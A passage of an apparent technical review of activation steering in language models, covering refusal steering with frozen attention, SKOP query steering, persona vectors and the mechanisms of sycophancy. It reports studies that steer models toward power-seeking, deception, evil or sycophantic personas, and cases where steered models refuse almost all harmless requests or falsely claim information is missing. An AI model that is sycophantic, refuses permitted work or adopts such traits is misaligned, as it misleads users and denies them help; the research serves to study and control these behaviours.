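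This is the term W_V r from the algebra of uniform steering, carried through to the residual stream. The head adds this term whichever positions it attends to. Blocking the term caused a loss of 47 points, 73% of the loss from freezing the values completely. The rest of that loss involves values that changed because earlier steered layers had processed the vector together with the text.

If most of what a head adds is the same whichever token it reads, it is less surprising that freezing the attention weights did so little harm.

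Cheng and colleagues translated these contributions into words by finding the vocabulary items that scored highest for each one. For one head in Gemma, these included "prohibition", "forbidding" and "safety"; for another, "never" and "malignant". When they directly translated the trained steering vector behind these examples, they got only unrelated strings, such as "httphttps". The heads' words are suggestive, but Cheng and colleagues picked them by hand from each head's top 20.

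### What frozen weights still allow

Frozen attention weights still carry steered values from one token to another, so the experiment does not show that refusal steering can work without information flowing between tokens. Suppose a head at the end of the prompt gives 30% of its attention to the word "knife" in a question about sharpening kitchen knives. With its weights frozen, it still gives that word 30%, but it now reads a steered value there, which earlier layers may have shifted towards danger. The final position then receives different information about the knife. The experiment rules out only rerouting, a change in how much attention each token gets.

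The stored weights also come from an unsteered model run on the steered reply. Once a reply begins with "I cannot", even an unsteered model will probably continue the refusal, and its attention weights will suit refusing. The test is therefore most demanding for the first few tokens. These matter a great deal for refusal, which steering a single token can sometimes trigger.

Refusal is also an easy case because steering did not have to preserve any dependence on context. With the vector pushing towards refusal, the models refused almost every harmless request and presumably kept refusing harmful ones, and a fixed push is enough to do that. Making a model refuse harmful requests more reliably while still answering harmless ones would require something more selective, and Cheng and colleagues did not test whether that would still work with the attention weights frozen.

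Steering had a noticeable side effect: on a broad sample of text, it raised perplexity from 12.8 to 17.6 in Gemma, from 12.0 to 15.8 in Llama and from 9.5 to 11.5 in Qwen. Cheng and colleagues did not repeat this measurement with the attention weights frozen. If perplexity returned to normal while refusal steering still worked, rerouting would be mostly a side effect.

Some evidence suggests that attention weights matter little for another behaviour, mathematical reasoning. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors that improve a model's answers to maths problems. They took a vector that acts just before the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and fed it to different parts of that layer. Adding it after the layer's attention step kept over half of the gain in accuracy. Feeding it to one particular head's values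 as well restored the rest, while feeding it to any single head's queries or keys had little effect.

In Llama 3.1 8B, adding the vector after attention kept about 70% of the gain, and no single head accounted for the rest. However, a vector trained to act after attention did as well as the original in both models. This is a weaker test than the one on refusal because only one attention step came after the edit, so changes in where the model attends had little opportunity to affect the result.

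### Steering only the queries

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, studied a form of steering that acts on attention weights alone. The method comes from Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO*, and adds a difference-in-means vector r to each head's queries:

qᵢ → qᵢ + λr

Here λ is the strength. The attention score of token j rises by

δⱼ = λ (r · kⱼ) / √d

This is the same shift that uniform steering produces through the queries, but here it is the only change. The values stay the same, and the vector does not enter the residual stream directly. If r is perpendicular to every difference between keys, all scores shift equally, so steering has no effect.

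Luo and colleagues therefore tried to protect the model's other abilities by removing from r the directions along which keys vary most, as estimated from ordinary tasks such as maths problems and reading comprehension. They then tested steering on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Removing directions that accounted for only 20% of the variance in keys largely ended the steering effect, while performance on other tasks recovered.

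The formula already implies that removing every direction of variation would end the effect, but the experiment showed that removing just a few nearly ended it. The directions that separate truthful from untruthful examples in query space overlap heavily with the directions along which keys differ most.

### Focus tokens, tail tokens and SKOP

Query steering is harmful when it takes attention away from tokens that a task depends on. For each head, Luo and colleagues define the focus tokens as the smallest set that receives 80% of the attention, and the tail as the rest. In texts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 were focus tokens.

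They then steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct towards power-seeking at strength 4 and compared each head's attention before and after steering, for each generated token. The focus tokens' share of attention fell by at least 10 percentage points in 31% of these comparisons, and by at least 25 in 10%.

In one maths problem, a pizza delivery costs $15 and the task is to find the total with a tip of one fifth. The steered model answered that it could not solve the problem because the pizza's cost was not given. At steering strength 5, it wrongly reported missing information in 11 of 100 maths problems, and its accuracy fell from 75% to 53%.

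Luo and colleagues' remedy, called SKOP (Steering via Key-Orthogonal Projections), blocks only the shifts between focus and tail tokens. For each head, they compute the matrix

M = average of (kₐ − k_b)(kₐ − k_b)ᵀ

over pairs of a focus token a and a tail token b. Its leading eigenvectors are the directions along which focus keys differ most from tail keys. SKOP collects enough of them to cover 90% of the total of the eigenvalues, places them in the columns of a matrix U, and subtracts the corresponding part of the steering vector:

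r̃ = r − UUᵀr

The new vector can still move attention from one focus token to another. SKOP uses it only in the 20% of heads where the original vector would most disturb the balance between focus and tail, and uses the original vector in the other heads.

On the same maths problems, SKOP brought accuracy back up to 70%, with one false report of missing information. Replies under SKOP scored 2.43 for power-seeking on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 2.50 under ordinary query steering and 1.15 without steering.

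Luo and colleagues report that, across their benchmarks, SKOP kept over 95% of the steering effect and reduced the damage to other tasks by a factor of five to seven. The average loss across their four tests of other abilities fell from 33 points to 4 in Llama and from 32 to 7 in Gemma 9B, or by factors of about 8 and 4.6. They chose the strength that steered each behaviour best and reused it on the other tasks, so ordinary query steering would do less damage than these results suggest for a user who accepted a weaker effect.

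A further experiment supports their account of where the damage comes from. They split each steering vector into the part SKOP keeps and the part it removes, and applied each part separately to the 20% of heads most at risk. The TruthfulQA column gives the percentage of answers that were both true and informative. The last column gives the average accuracy on a commonsense test and a maths test.

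| Added to the high-risk heads | TruthfulQA | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.1 | 72.9 |
| The full vector | 54.5 | 43.8 |
| The part that SKOP keeps | 53.5 | 66.9 |
| The part that SKOP removes | 47.8 | 54.5 |
| The removed part, scaled to the length of the kept part | 52.3 | 28.2 |

The kept part produced 88% of the full vector's gain in truthfulness and 21% of its damage. The removed part could also steer the model when it was long enough, but it did much more damage. So moving attention between focus and tail tokens can change behaviour, but most of the change does not depend on moving attention this way.

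SKOP's high retention of the steering effect is partly due to the 80% of heads whose steering vectors it leaves unmodified. Steering only those heads gave a TruthfulQA score of 58.2, compared with 64.1 for SKOP at the same strength, so they could account for about two thirds of its gain. Luo and colleagues suspect that the rest comes mainly from shifts in attention among focus tokens, but they did not isolate these shifts from other possible causes.

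SKOP's benefit was larger in long texts. Luo and colleagues steered Llama to put its replies in quotation marks while it looked for a fact hidden in irrelevant text. With 16,000 tokens of text, the model found the fact 97.8% of the time without steering, 72.6% with ordinary query steering and 88.2% with SKOP. It used quotation marks in 71.6% of replies with SKOP, compared with 36.4% with ordinary query steering. At 1,000 tokens, ordinary query steering produced quotation marks slightly more often than SKOP, in 88.5% of replies compared with 84.6%. This test covered one model and one formatting rule.

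### Why the two results are compatible

Both teams blocked their vector's influence on attention weights, but they had added the vectors in different places. A vector added to the queries can only redirect attention in the layer where it acts, so blocking that leaves it with no effect. A vector added to the residual stream also enters the values, the feed-forward networks and eventually the output layer, so it can still act through them when its influence on attention weights is blocked. Luo and colleagues' result therefore doesn't show that every method of steering truthfulness needs to redirect attention, and Cheng and colleagues' result doesn't show that redirecting attention is useless.

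Torop and colleagues compared the routes more directly by adding vectors to the queries, the values or both. To test truthfulness, they asked models to choose between two answers and, separately, to write their own. The table gives the percentage of choices that were correct and the percentage of written answers that were both true and informative.

| Vector added to | Llama 3.1 8B, choosing | Llama 3.1 8B, writing | Gemma 2 9B, choosing | Gemma 2 9B, writing |
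|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.0 | 46.1 | 83.5 | 67.5 |
| Queries | 84.4 | 65.8 | 86.8 | 75.7 |
| Values | 79.0 | 83.1 | 86.0 | 82.7 |
| Both | 84.4 | 80.7 | 87.7 | 86.4 |

Steering the queries worked better than steering the values on multiple-choice questions, though only slightly in Gemma, while steering the values worked better when models had to write their own responses. Torop and colleagues suggest that steering the queries helps with multiple choice because the prompt contains the right answer, so attending more to that answer is useful. Redirecting attention is less useful when the answer is not in the prompt.

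If they are right, refusal steering has little need to change where the model attends, because the vector itself pushes the model towards refusal. For cross-token behaviours, the right response depends by definition on something elsewhere in the text, so the 8.83% figure may be a poor guide to them.

Part of the contrast could also be explained by how strongly queries and values can be steered before the output degrades. Torop and colleagues found that vectors added to the queries could be three to eight times as large as those added to the values before this happened. A vector added to the shared input of the attention heads reaches queries and values at the same strength, so the values reach their limit while the change to the queries is still modest. The same probably applies to vectors in the residual stream. If so, Cheng and colleagues may have found little rerouting of attention partly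 because steering strong enough to cause more would have ruined the text first.

Even value steering may work partly by changing where the model attends, because altered values can change attention in later layers. Torop and colleagues did not freeze the attention weights in those layers, so some of the gain in truthfulness could come from changes in those weights.

Cheng and colleagues tested only refusal, and they acknowledge that some of their findings may be specific to it. They also steered each model at only one layer, the one where the difference-in-means vector worked best. A vector added at an earlier layer would pass through more attention layers, so its effect might depend more on changes in where the model attends. Luo and colleagues steered every layer, but only through the queries.

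### The same test on sycophancy and instruction following

There is some reason to expect frozen attention weights to matter more for sycophancy. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied multiple-choice science questions that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered correctly until the user suggested a wrong answer. They copied activations from runs without the user's opinion into runs with it, to find the layers and heads where this restored the correct answer.

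Sycophancy arose in two stages. From about layer 12, some attention heads wrote the user's opinion into the final token's residual stream. From layer 17, other heads retrieved the answer, and the opinion made them retrieve the wrong option. Disabling a small set of the early heads removed most of the sycophancy and hardly changed accuracy on questions without an opinion. In Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the opinion signal was spread over more heads.

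Retrieving from a different option may involve a change in attention weights, but Chen and colleagues' experiment can't confirm this because they copied the heads' complete outputs, which combine weights and values. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) offers more direct evidence about attention in Gemma 3. The heads whose activations best reveal sycophancy attend mostly to the later part of the dialogue, which contains the user's disagreement. Steering these heads reduces sycophancy, and the paper suggests that it may do so by weakening their link to that disagreement.

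A frozen-attention test could check whether steering against sycophancy depends on redirecting attention. A researcher would take questions on which the user suggests a wrong answer and the unsteered model repeats it, then steer the model while holding the attention weights fixed from the unsteered run. If steering no longer restored the correct answer, it had depended on redirecting attention. If it still did, its effects through the value vectors and feed-forward networks were enough. Single-letter answers would avoid a complication of the refusal test, where the model attends to its own steered reply as it generates.

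The researcher would also need cases in which the user is right, since a vector that simply pushes the model towards disagreement could keep its effect when attention patterns are frozen too. That result would help show whether steering works by changing attention, but not whether it makes the model better at telling when the user is wrong.

Looking at attention patterns can't replace this test, because a clear internal difference need not affect the output. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) prompted Gemma 2 to agree with users out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. The three kinds of agreement were perfectly distinguishable in the activations at layer 18, but removing the directions that distinguished them there had little effect on the output. The same could be true of a visible shift in attention.

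Changing where the model attends is known to work for instruction following. In *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025) added a constant B to the attention scores of all the tokens in an instruction, in every head and layer. This multiplies their attention relative to other tokens by e^B. On 15 tasks, mostly using Llama 3 8B Instruct, the method matched or outperformed both the instruction alone and several kinds of steering vector. If B is too large, the model attends too little to details in the user's request that it needs for a relevant answer.

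This method requires knowing which tokens make up the instruction, but a uniform steering vector doesn't use that information. The method's success therefore doesn't show that steering vectors improve instruction following in the same way. Freezing the attention weights during steering would help show how a vector works. If the vector stopped working, it was probably making the model attend more to the instruction, but if it still worked, it could be producing the requested behaviour directly.

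Changing the instruction would show the difference. Suppose a vector makes a model obey a request to put its reply in quotation marks, and the user then asks for capital letters instead. The model should now reply in capitals if the vector strengthens attention to the instruction, but would still use quotation marks if the vector supplies the behaviour.

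## Persona and character traits: where uniform steering works and how unevenly

A persona is a good candidate for uniform steering because it affects nearly every token of a reply. A cheerful model tends to sound cheerful from the first sentence to the last, so roughly the same push could help at every position. To put this more exactly, suppose a researcher runs one fixed reply through a model twice, once after a system prompt that asks for the trait and once after a neutral one. The difference between the two activations at token t is

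Δₜ = v + eₜ

where v is the average difference over the whole reply and eₜ is the part peculiar to that token. Uniform steering supplies v and leaves out eₜ. It should work well when v is large compared with the typical eₜ, and badly when the persona requires something special at a few tokens. An impression of Marie Curie, for example, has to mention radium at the right moment, and no constant push specifies when that is.

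### Extracting and testing a persona vector

The usual recipe comes from *Persona Vectors* (Runjin Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025). Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, use it in this form:

1. Write five pairs of system prompts. One prompt in each pair encourages the trait and the other suppresses it.
2. Generate replies to 20 questions under all ten prompts, which gives 200 replies.
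3. Average the residual stream over all the tokens of each reply. Subtract the mean for the suppressing prompts from the mean for the encouraging ones.
4. Add a multiple of the resulting vector at every reply token, and have another language model score replies to 20 new questions, from 0 to 100, for the trait and for coherence.

CAA takes its vector from a single answer letter, whereas this recipe averages over whole replies. *Persona Matters* (2026) computes three versions of each vector, from all the prompt tokens, all the reply tokens or the last prompt token, and steers with the reply version. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also found that the reply version steered better than the one from the last prompt token. Averaging over the reply gives an estimate of v but discards the order of the tokens, so the vector cannot record that one token mattered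 because of another.

*Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) tests whether steering changes a model's decisions, since a judge's score might reflect only the tone of a reply. Sun and Zhang built an altruism vector for Qwen 2.5 7B from replies to 50 moral dilemmas, then had the steered model play economic games. In the Dictator Game, a player decides how much of $100 to give to someone who has no say. The model gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with it, so the vector changed the model's decisions as well as its tone.

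Negative steering was less effective. Mild steering made the model slightly more selfish, but strong steering raised its offers again in two of the games.

A forgiveness vector gave a more worrying result. In a version of the Trust Game where the other player had already betrayed the model, stronger steering made the model's replies sound more forgiving but its choices less forgiving. In the steered replies, the model described rebuilding confidence through small, careful transfers of around $30. The right amount to send depends on what the other player did earlier in the text, so a constant steering vector may have changed the tone of the reply without producing the intended response to that history. However, the result comes from one small model, and the same judge model both rated the replies and extracted the decisions.

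A vector can still capture a relation between two parties if the relation stays the same throughout the conversation. Sun and Zhang built separate vectors for the model's own altruism and for the altruism it expects from others. The vectors for expected altruism changed the model's predictions about other players more than the vectors for its own altruism did.

Evidence from personality questionnaires is mixed. *PERSONA* (2026) steered along the Big Five personality traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness, and found that questionnaire scores rose almost in proportion to steering strength, with correlations above 0.9 for most traits. Adding an "outgoing" vector to a "compassionate" one raised both matching scores. But *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites Frising and Balcells, who found that Big Five directions detected traits well but steered them less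 effectively, and Bhandari and colleagues, who found that the directions were not independent of one another.

### Fifty behaviours

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025, revised 2026), Bas and Novak tested steering on 50 behaviours in five categories. They steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 with vectors made by the persona recipe, and compared the results with telling the same model who to be. The table gives average trait scores for four of the categories.

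| Category | Examples | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | Extraversion, neuroticism | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment behaviours | Deception, sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes | Pirate, vegan advocate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie, Alan Turing | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Results for the fifth category, style and format, varied a lot. For instance, steering could produce double spacing but often did worse than prompting at producing capital letters.

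Bas and Novak conclude that steering can amplify a disposition the model already has but can't supply the knowledge that an identity requires. This fits the split between v and eₜ, because biographical facts belong at particular tokens.

The ranking of the categories is less secure. When Bas and Novak varied the steering strength from 1 to 20, archetypes and style cues had the highest peak scores, while personality traits and misalignment behaviours peaked lower and declined sooner. Public figures did worst in both comparisons, so that is the firmest category result. The scores also measure how strongly the steered model shows a trait, not how much it changed from the unsteered model. A chat model is probably agreeable and conscientious already, so it could score well on those traits with little help from the vector.

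As steering strength increased, trait expression in every category rose, peaked and then fell, but coherence and relevance fell throughout. We should expect this decline if a large shared vector outweighs the differences between tokens, as in the strong-steering limit that Taimeshkanov and colleagues derived. Averaged over all trials, steered replies scored 44 for relevance and 49 for coherence, while prompted replies scored about 80 and 88.

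Bas and Novak also tested whether they could predict which behaviours would respond to steering. Across the 50 behaviours, the separation between positive and negative examples had almost no correlation with trait score (−0.045), although they had expected wider separation to produce better vectors. The amount of data seemed to matter more. For the vegan persona, vectors made from more examples allowed stronger steering before quality collapsed.

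### Three attention heads

Izawa and colleagues suspected that steering damages coherence because the residual stream mixes the persona with unrelated information. They looked for the place where the persona enters the stream. In both Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the persona vector's direction turned sharply after one attention layer (layer 20 in Qwen, 14 in Llama) and then stayed nearly constant. Within that layer, they gave head i the score

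sᵢ = (fᵢ W_O,ᵢ) · f_attn

where fᵢ is the difference in means for the head's own output, W_O,ᵢ maps that output into the residual stream, and f_attn is the difference in means for the output of the whole attention layer. The same three heads scored highest for all six personas they tried: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and a helpless "loser". Izawa and colleagues call them style modulation heads.

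To test whether Qwen needs these heads to adopt a persona, they prompted it to adopt one and zeroed the outputs of these heads and of similar heads in two other layers. Trait scores fell sharply, while coherence and MMLU scores stayed stable. Disabling random heads did not have this effect on trait scores.

This suggests how a persona can depend on information from other tokens and still suit uniform steering. The system prompt comes at the start of the text, and reply tokens can access it only through attention. These heads plausibly carry the persona from the system prompt to each reply token. If their output is nearly the same every time, a constant vector can replace it.

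Izawa and colleagues then compared steering these heads with steering at other places, using a constant vector at every reply token for both. They measured the average trait control they could achieve while keeping coherence at 80 or above. Each condition amplified or suppressed one persona. Steering the three heads did best in 11 of 12 conditions in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama. The three exceptions in Llama were attempts to make it more evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination, where steering the residual stream just after attention did best and the heads came second. Coherence fell fastest when they steered the residual stream after the feed-forward network, which is the usual choice.

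It would be easy to read this as a victory for more targeted steering over uniform steering, but it isn't one in the sense that matters here. Adding αfᵢ to the output of each chosen head adds

α Σᵢ fᵢ W_O,ᵢ

to the residual stream after attention. That is the same vector at every reply token. The method is therefore uniform steering with a better vector, and its advantage comes from leaving out unwanted directions rather than from treating tokens differently.

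Some standard tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's output. MMLU scores changed by at most 0.5% for every persona except hallucination, even at steering strengths that made the text incoherent. The pattern of three heads in one layer may not hold for bigger models, since Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 30B had such heads in several layers.

### Steering combined with evidence in the prompt

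A model can also pick up a persona from examples. If the prompt contains enough questions answered as a narcissist would answer them, the model starts to answer that way too. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) used this in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* to test what happens when steering is combined with evidence spread over many tokens.

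They treat the model as holding a degree of belief in a concept, such as "I am a narcissist". By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of a belief are the prior log-odds plus the weight of the evidence. Examples in the prompt add evidence, with diminishing returns. Steering shifts the prior. If p is the probability of the answer that fits the persona, then

ln(p/(1 − p)) = b + aα + γNᵏ

where N is the number of examples, α is the steering strength, and b is the log-odds with neither. The constants a and γ measure how much steering and examples count, and k is below 1 because later examples add less than earlier ones. The steering term is linear for a simple reason. Suppose the log-odds of the concept are a linear function of the activation, w·h + c. Adding αv then changes them by α(w·v), whatever h was.

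Take invented values b = −4, γ = 1 and k = ½, and a vector that adds 2 to the log-odds.

| Examples | Log-odds, unsteered | Probability | Log-odds, steered | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 1.8% | −2 | 11.9% |
| 4 | −2 | 11.9% | 0 | 50% |
| 16 | 0 | 50% | 2 | 88.1% |
| 64 | 4 | 98.2% | 6 | 99.8% |

Adding the vector reduces the number of examples needed for even odds from 16 to 4, while subtracting it would raise the number to 36. Adding it increases the probability by 38 percentage points after 4 or 16 examples but by less than 2 after 64. The vector's effect on the probability therefore depends heavily on the context, even though its effect on the log-odds does not.

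Bigelow and colleagues tested this on five personas in Llama 3.1 8B: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. The model had to say whether it would make a given statement. "Yes" matched the persona for half the statements and "no" for the other half, so the model couldn't succeed by learning to favour one word. For each persona, they fitted the four constants to 725 averages, one for each combination of 29 steering strengths and 25 example counts from 0 to 128.

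Predicted and actual probabilities correlated at 0.98 for steering strengths not used in the fitting. The figures were similar for Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 70B. The correlation was 0.87 for more ordinary traits that the model already tended to show, such as an interest in science.

Most S-shaped curves that run from near 0 to near 1 correlate highly with one another, so a correlation of 0.98 is a less demanding test than it sounds. The formula also predicts the crossover point, which is the number of examples the model needs before the persona becomes more likely than not. This is a stronger test, and the predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the observed numbers in Llama 3.1 8B.

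If the terms do add, steering changes the model's starting point but not the weight it gives to the examples. That would suit someone who wants to strengthen or weaken a persona. It would be less useful for making a model weigh a particular kind of evidence differently, such as giving less weight to a user's opinion on questions of fact.

The fit could be good even if steering had opposite effects on different questions, because each of the 725 values averages over 100 random sequences of examples with different target questions. The experiment also did not show how steering interacts with conflicting evidence, because every example in a prompt supported the persona.

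Additivity also fails when steering is too strong. It held for strengths between −3 and 3 for the three darker personas and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the two nihilistic ones. At much larger strengths, the answers drifted towards 50% even after many examples, so the steering had removed the influence of the context.

### Why some inputs move the wrong way

The variation that these averages could hide is large. In the experiments of Braun and colleagues, CAA moved about a third of individual answers the wrong way. Braun (2025) gives a fuller account of the same 36 datasets in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, testing seven ways of writing the training prompts. In the six most steerable datasets, between 9.5% and 22.5% of answers moved the wrong way, depending on the type of prompt. In the six least steerable, about half did, which is no better than chance.

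Two properties of the training activations predicted which datasets would fail. One is how well the differences between matching and non-matching answers agree in direction. If all the individual differences have length L, the length of their average is

‖v‖ = L × (average cosine between each difference and v)

so disagreement shows up as a short vector. In the most steerable datasets, the individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector, which corresponds to an average cosine of roughly 0.5. In the least steerable ones they were more than four times as long, or an average cosine below 0.25. How much the lengths of the differences varied, relative to their mean, hardly distinguished good datasets from bad, so the trouble seems to come from the direction of the push and not from its size.

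The other predictor is how clearly the two sets of activations separate along the steering vector, relative to how widely each set spreads:

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²))

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the activations' positions along v, calculated separately for matching (+) and non-matching (−) activations. If the means are 10 units apart, d′ is 5 when both standard deviations are 2, and 0.5 when both are 20.

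This may partly explain why Bas and Novak found no link between separation and success. They describe their measure both as a distance between activations and as a difference between trait scores, and neither accounts for the spread. They also tried to predict the final trait score, while Braun and colleagues predicted the change that steering produced.

Better training prompts did not solve the problem. Vectors from different types of prompt often pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, yet they tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. Braun concludes that the problem comes from how the model represents each behaviour, and that adding a constant vector is too simple for some behaviours, but acknowledges that this evidence is correlational.

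Braun also found that trained linear classifiers could separate the two sets of activations even in the datasets that resisted steering. This is weak evidence for a better steering direction, because with 1,000 activations in a space of 4,096 dimensions, some direction will almost always separate any two groups perfectly.

### Computed across tokens, or just inconsistent?

One explanation of these failures is that the behaviour depends on relations between tokens, and a constant vector can't adjust to them. Another is that the steering direction differs between examples for reasons unrelated to token interactions.

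Robertson and colleagues provide the best evidence for the first explanation. They took differences at the last prompt token, by which point attention has gathered information from the whole prompt, and measured the average cosine similarity between pairs of them. For some concepts, different system prompts agreed on the direction for any one question, but that direction rotated from question to question. They call the ratio

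G = (average similarity within a question) / (average similarity over all pairs)

the concept's granularity. If the similarity is 0.8 within questions and 0.4 overall, G is 2. Noisy system prompts would lower both figures, so a high G suggests that the useful direction depends on what the question says. Higher granularity went with a lower best score (a correlation of −0.46) and a longer search for good settings (0.44). Better ways of averaging the examples mostly helped the concepts whose granularity was low.

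The same study also supports the second explanation. Many evaluations use one layer and one strength for every behaviour, so a poor result could come from a bad vector or a bad setting. Robertson and colleagues searched over both settings for 20 concepts in three models, and argue that a useful vector usually exists but can take a lot of searching to find. Searching only the 15 layers where the differences agreed best reduced the average number of trials needed to get within 5% of the best score from 13.7 to 8.2. A correlation of −0.46 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the best scores.

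The direction could also rotate because a trait combines several narrower traits. A dataset about political views might include questions on taxes and on gun control, each with its own direction, even if the model handles each topic simply. The answer format is another possible cause. Braun notes that Tan and colleagues (2024) traced much of the variation between individual inputs to the answer tokens. A vector that partly encodes "choose A" will move the answer the wrong way whenever B is the target.

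A single vector can also control a behaviour that depends on interactions between tokens. Whether a request is harmful often depends on several words together, as with "kill the process" and "kill the neighbour", yet Cheng and colleagues controlled refusal almost completely with one vector. Once attention has combined the words, the result may lie along one consistent direction.

A high failure rate shows that the direction is inconsistent but gives little indication of why. A better test would keep the question fixed, change one earlier token so that the right response changes, and check whether the difference vector changes direction. If it changed direction in the same way across many topics, the relation between tokens would be the likely cause. If the direction varied only from topic to topic, the trait would look more like a bundle of separate traits. In either case, giving each token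 its own strength, as discussed below for instruction following, would not be enough, because it rescales the vector without changing its direction.

### The current cost

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) asks how much steering a model can take before it loses more ability than its user will accept. Raj applied CAA to seven behaviours, including sycophancy, corrigibility and survival instinct, in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Raj steered each behaviour in both directions, giving 56 cases. For each case, Raj picked the strength with the largest effect that kept losses on three tests of knowledge and reasoning within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, and then checked the choice on new data.

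| Allowed loss | Cases where any steering was allowed | Cases that held up on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 |

The effect on behaviour held up in 23 of the 24 cases under the strictest limit, but losses stayed within that limit in only 9. Raj points out that this is partly statistical, because a case passed only if the lower end of its confidence interval stayed within the limit. If steering changes whether the model is right on 5% of 1,500 questions, with as many gains as losses, its average accuracy is unchanged, but the interval still reaches down to about −1.1 points, so the case fails. The results for the 3-point limit are a better guide to the actual losses.

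The steering that passed these limits had a fairly mild effect, raising the probability of the target answer by 12 percentage points on average. Random vectors of the same length and vectors made from the same examples with shuffled labels had almost no effect, so the effect depends on the learned direction.

Abilities outside the three protected tests declined more. At the settings chosen for a loss of 3 points, accuracy on grade-school maths problems fell by 10 points on average, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6%. The maths test had only 64 questions, and the fall was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 cases.

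Raj also had three of the behaviours judged in free-form replies, on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Behaviour | Steered down | Unsteered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Sycophancy was the only behaviour that steering both increased and decreased as intended. Steering against hallucination slightly increased it, although the vector and strength were chosen because they reduced hallucination on multiple-choice questions. A vector that shifts the choice between two given answers may therefore fail to control answers that the model writes itself.

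## Sycophancy: less agreement, or less dependence on what the user believes?

Raj's steering lowered sycophancy scores, but a lower score is ambiguous. The model may have become less inclined to agree with anyone, including users who are right, or its answers may depend less on what the user believes.

### How a user's opinion reaches the answer

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, with and without a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B". The option the user named was always wrong, but the models chose it 63.7% of the time on average (range 46.6% to 95.1%).

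To see when the user's opinion takes effect, Wang and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies a model's output layer to activations from an earlier layer to show which answer is ahead there. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neither the correct answer nor the user's was ahead in the first ten layers. Without an opinion, the correct answer pulled ahead between layers 16 and 19. With an opinion, the user's answer pulled ahead instead, and the correct answer never built up a clear lead. The output distributions with and without the opinion stayed close until the last few layers, then diverged sharply. Wang and colleagues therefore describe two stages, a shift in preference followed by a deeper change in the model's representations.

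The first stage fits Chen and colleagues' finding that attention heads in the same model start to retrieve the wrong option at about layer 17. The evidence for a separate second stage is weaker because the logit lens is unreliable in early layers, where two distributions may look alike only because neither is sharp yet.

Wang and colleagues also copied activations between runs at layer 32, where they found the largest divergence (elsewhere the paper puts the peak at about layer 23). Inserting the activation from the run without an opinion reduced Llama's sycophancy by 36%. The reverse swap raised it to 47% on prompts without an opinion. But Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so a swap at the last one is close to swapping the answer itself. The swaps confirm that the opinion has reached the output by then but don't show where it overrides the model's knowledge.

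Whether users introduced themselves as beginners, intermediates or experts made little difference; within any one model, the sycophancy rate varied by at most 4.4 percentage points. Grammatical person mattered more, with "I believe" producing 13.6 points more sycophancy on average than "they believe". *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern when a fictitious expert endorsed a wrong answer. The study estimated how much each token of the prompt contributed to the model's choice, and in sycophantic answers the expert's claim contributed more than the credentials did. Moving the same claim from before the question to after it raised sycophancy in all five models, by up to 9.9 points.

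Some models do take a source's reliability into account. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested four frontier models and found that they followed a wrong claim more often when its source was described as more accurate. An expert or a reference work swayed them far more often than the user's own belief. This may differ from the earlier result because the models were newer and the claims came from outside sources instead of from users describing themselves.

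Shapira and colleagues also told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. This hardly changed how much the user's false belief shifted the models' answers, which suggests that factual sycophancy is more a matter of giving an unsupported claim too much weight than of pleasing an audience.

### When a constant push is enough

A small model shows what a constant push can do about this. Let the log-odds of agreeing with the user be

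t + k when the user is right, and t − k when the user is wrong

where t is the model's general tendency to defer and k measures how well it knows the answer. Steering adds a constant s to both. The table starts from t = 2 and k = 1.

| Shift s | Log-odds, user right | Agreement | Log-odds, user wrong | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 95% | 1 | 73% |
| −2 | 1 | 73% | −1 | 27% |
| −4 | −1 | 27% | −3 | 5% |

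If the model always gives the likelier reply, it accepts true and false claims alike without steering. A shift of −2 makes it accept the true ones and reject the false ones, and a shift of −4 makes it reject both. The push works only if

−k < t + s < k

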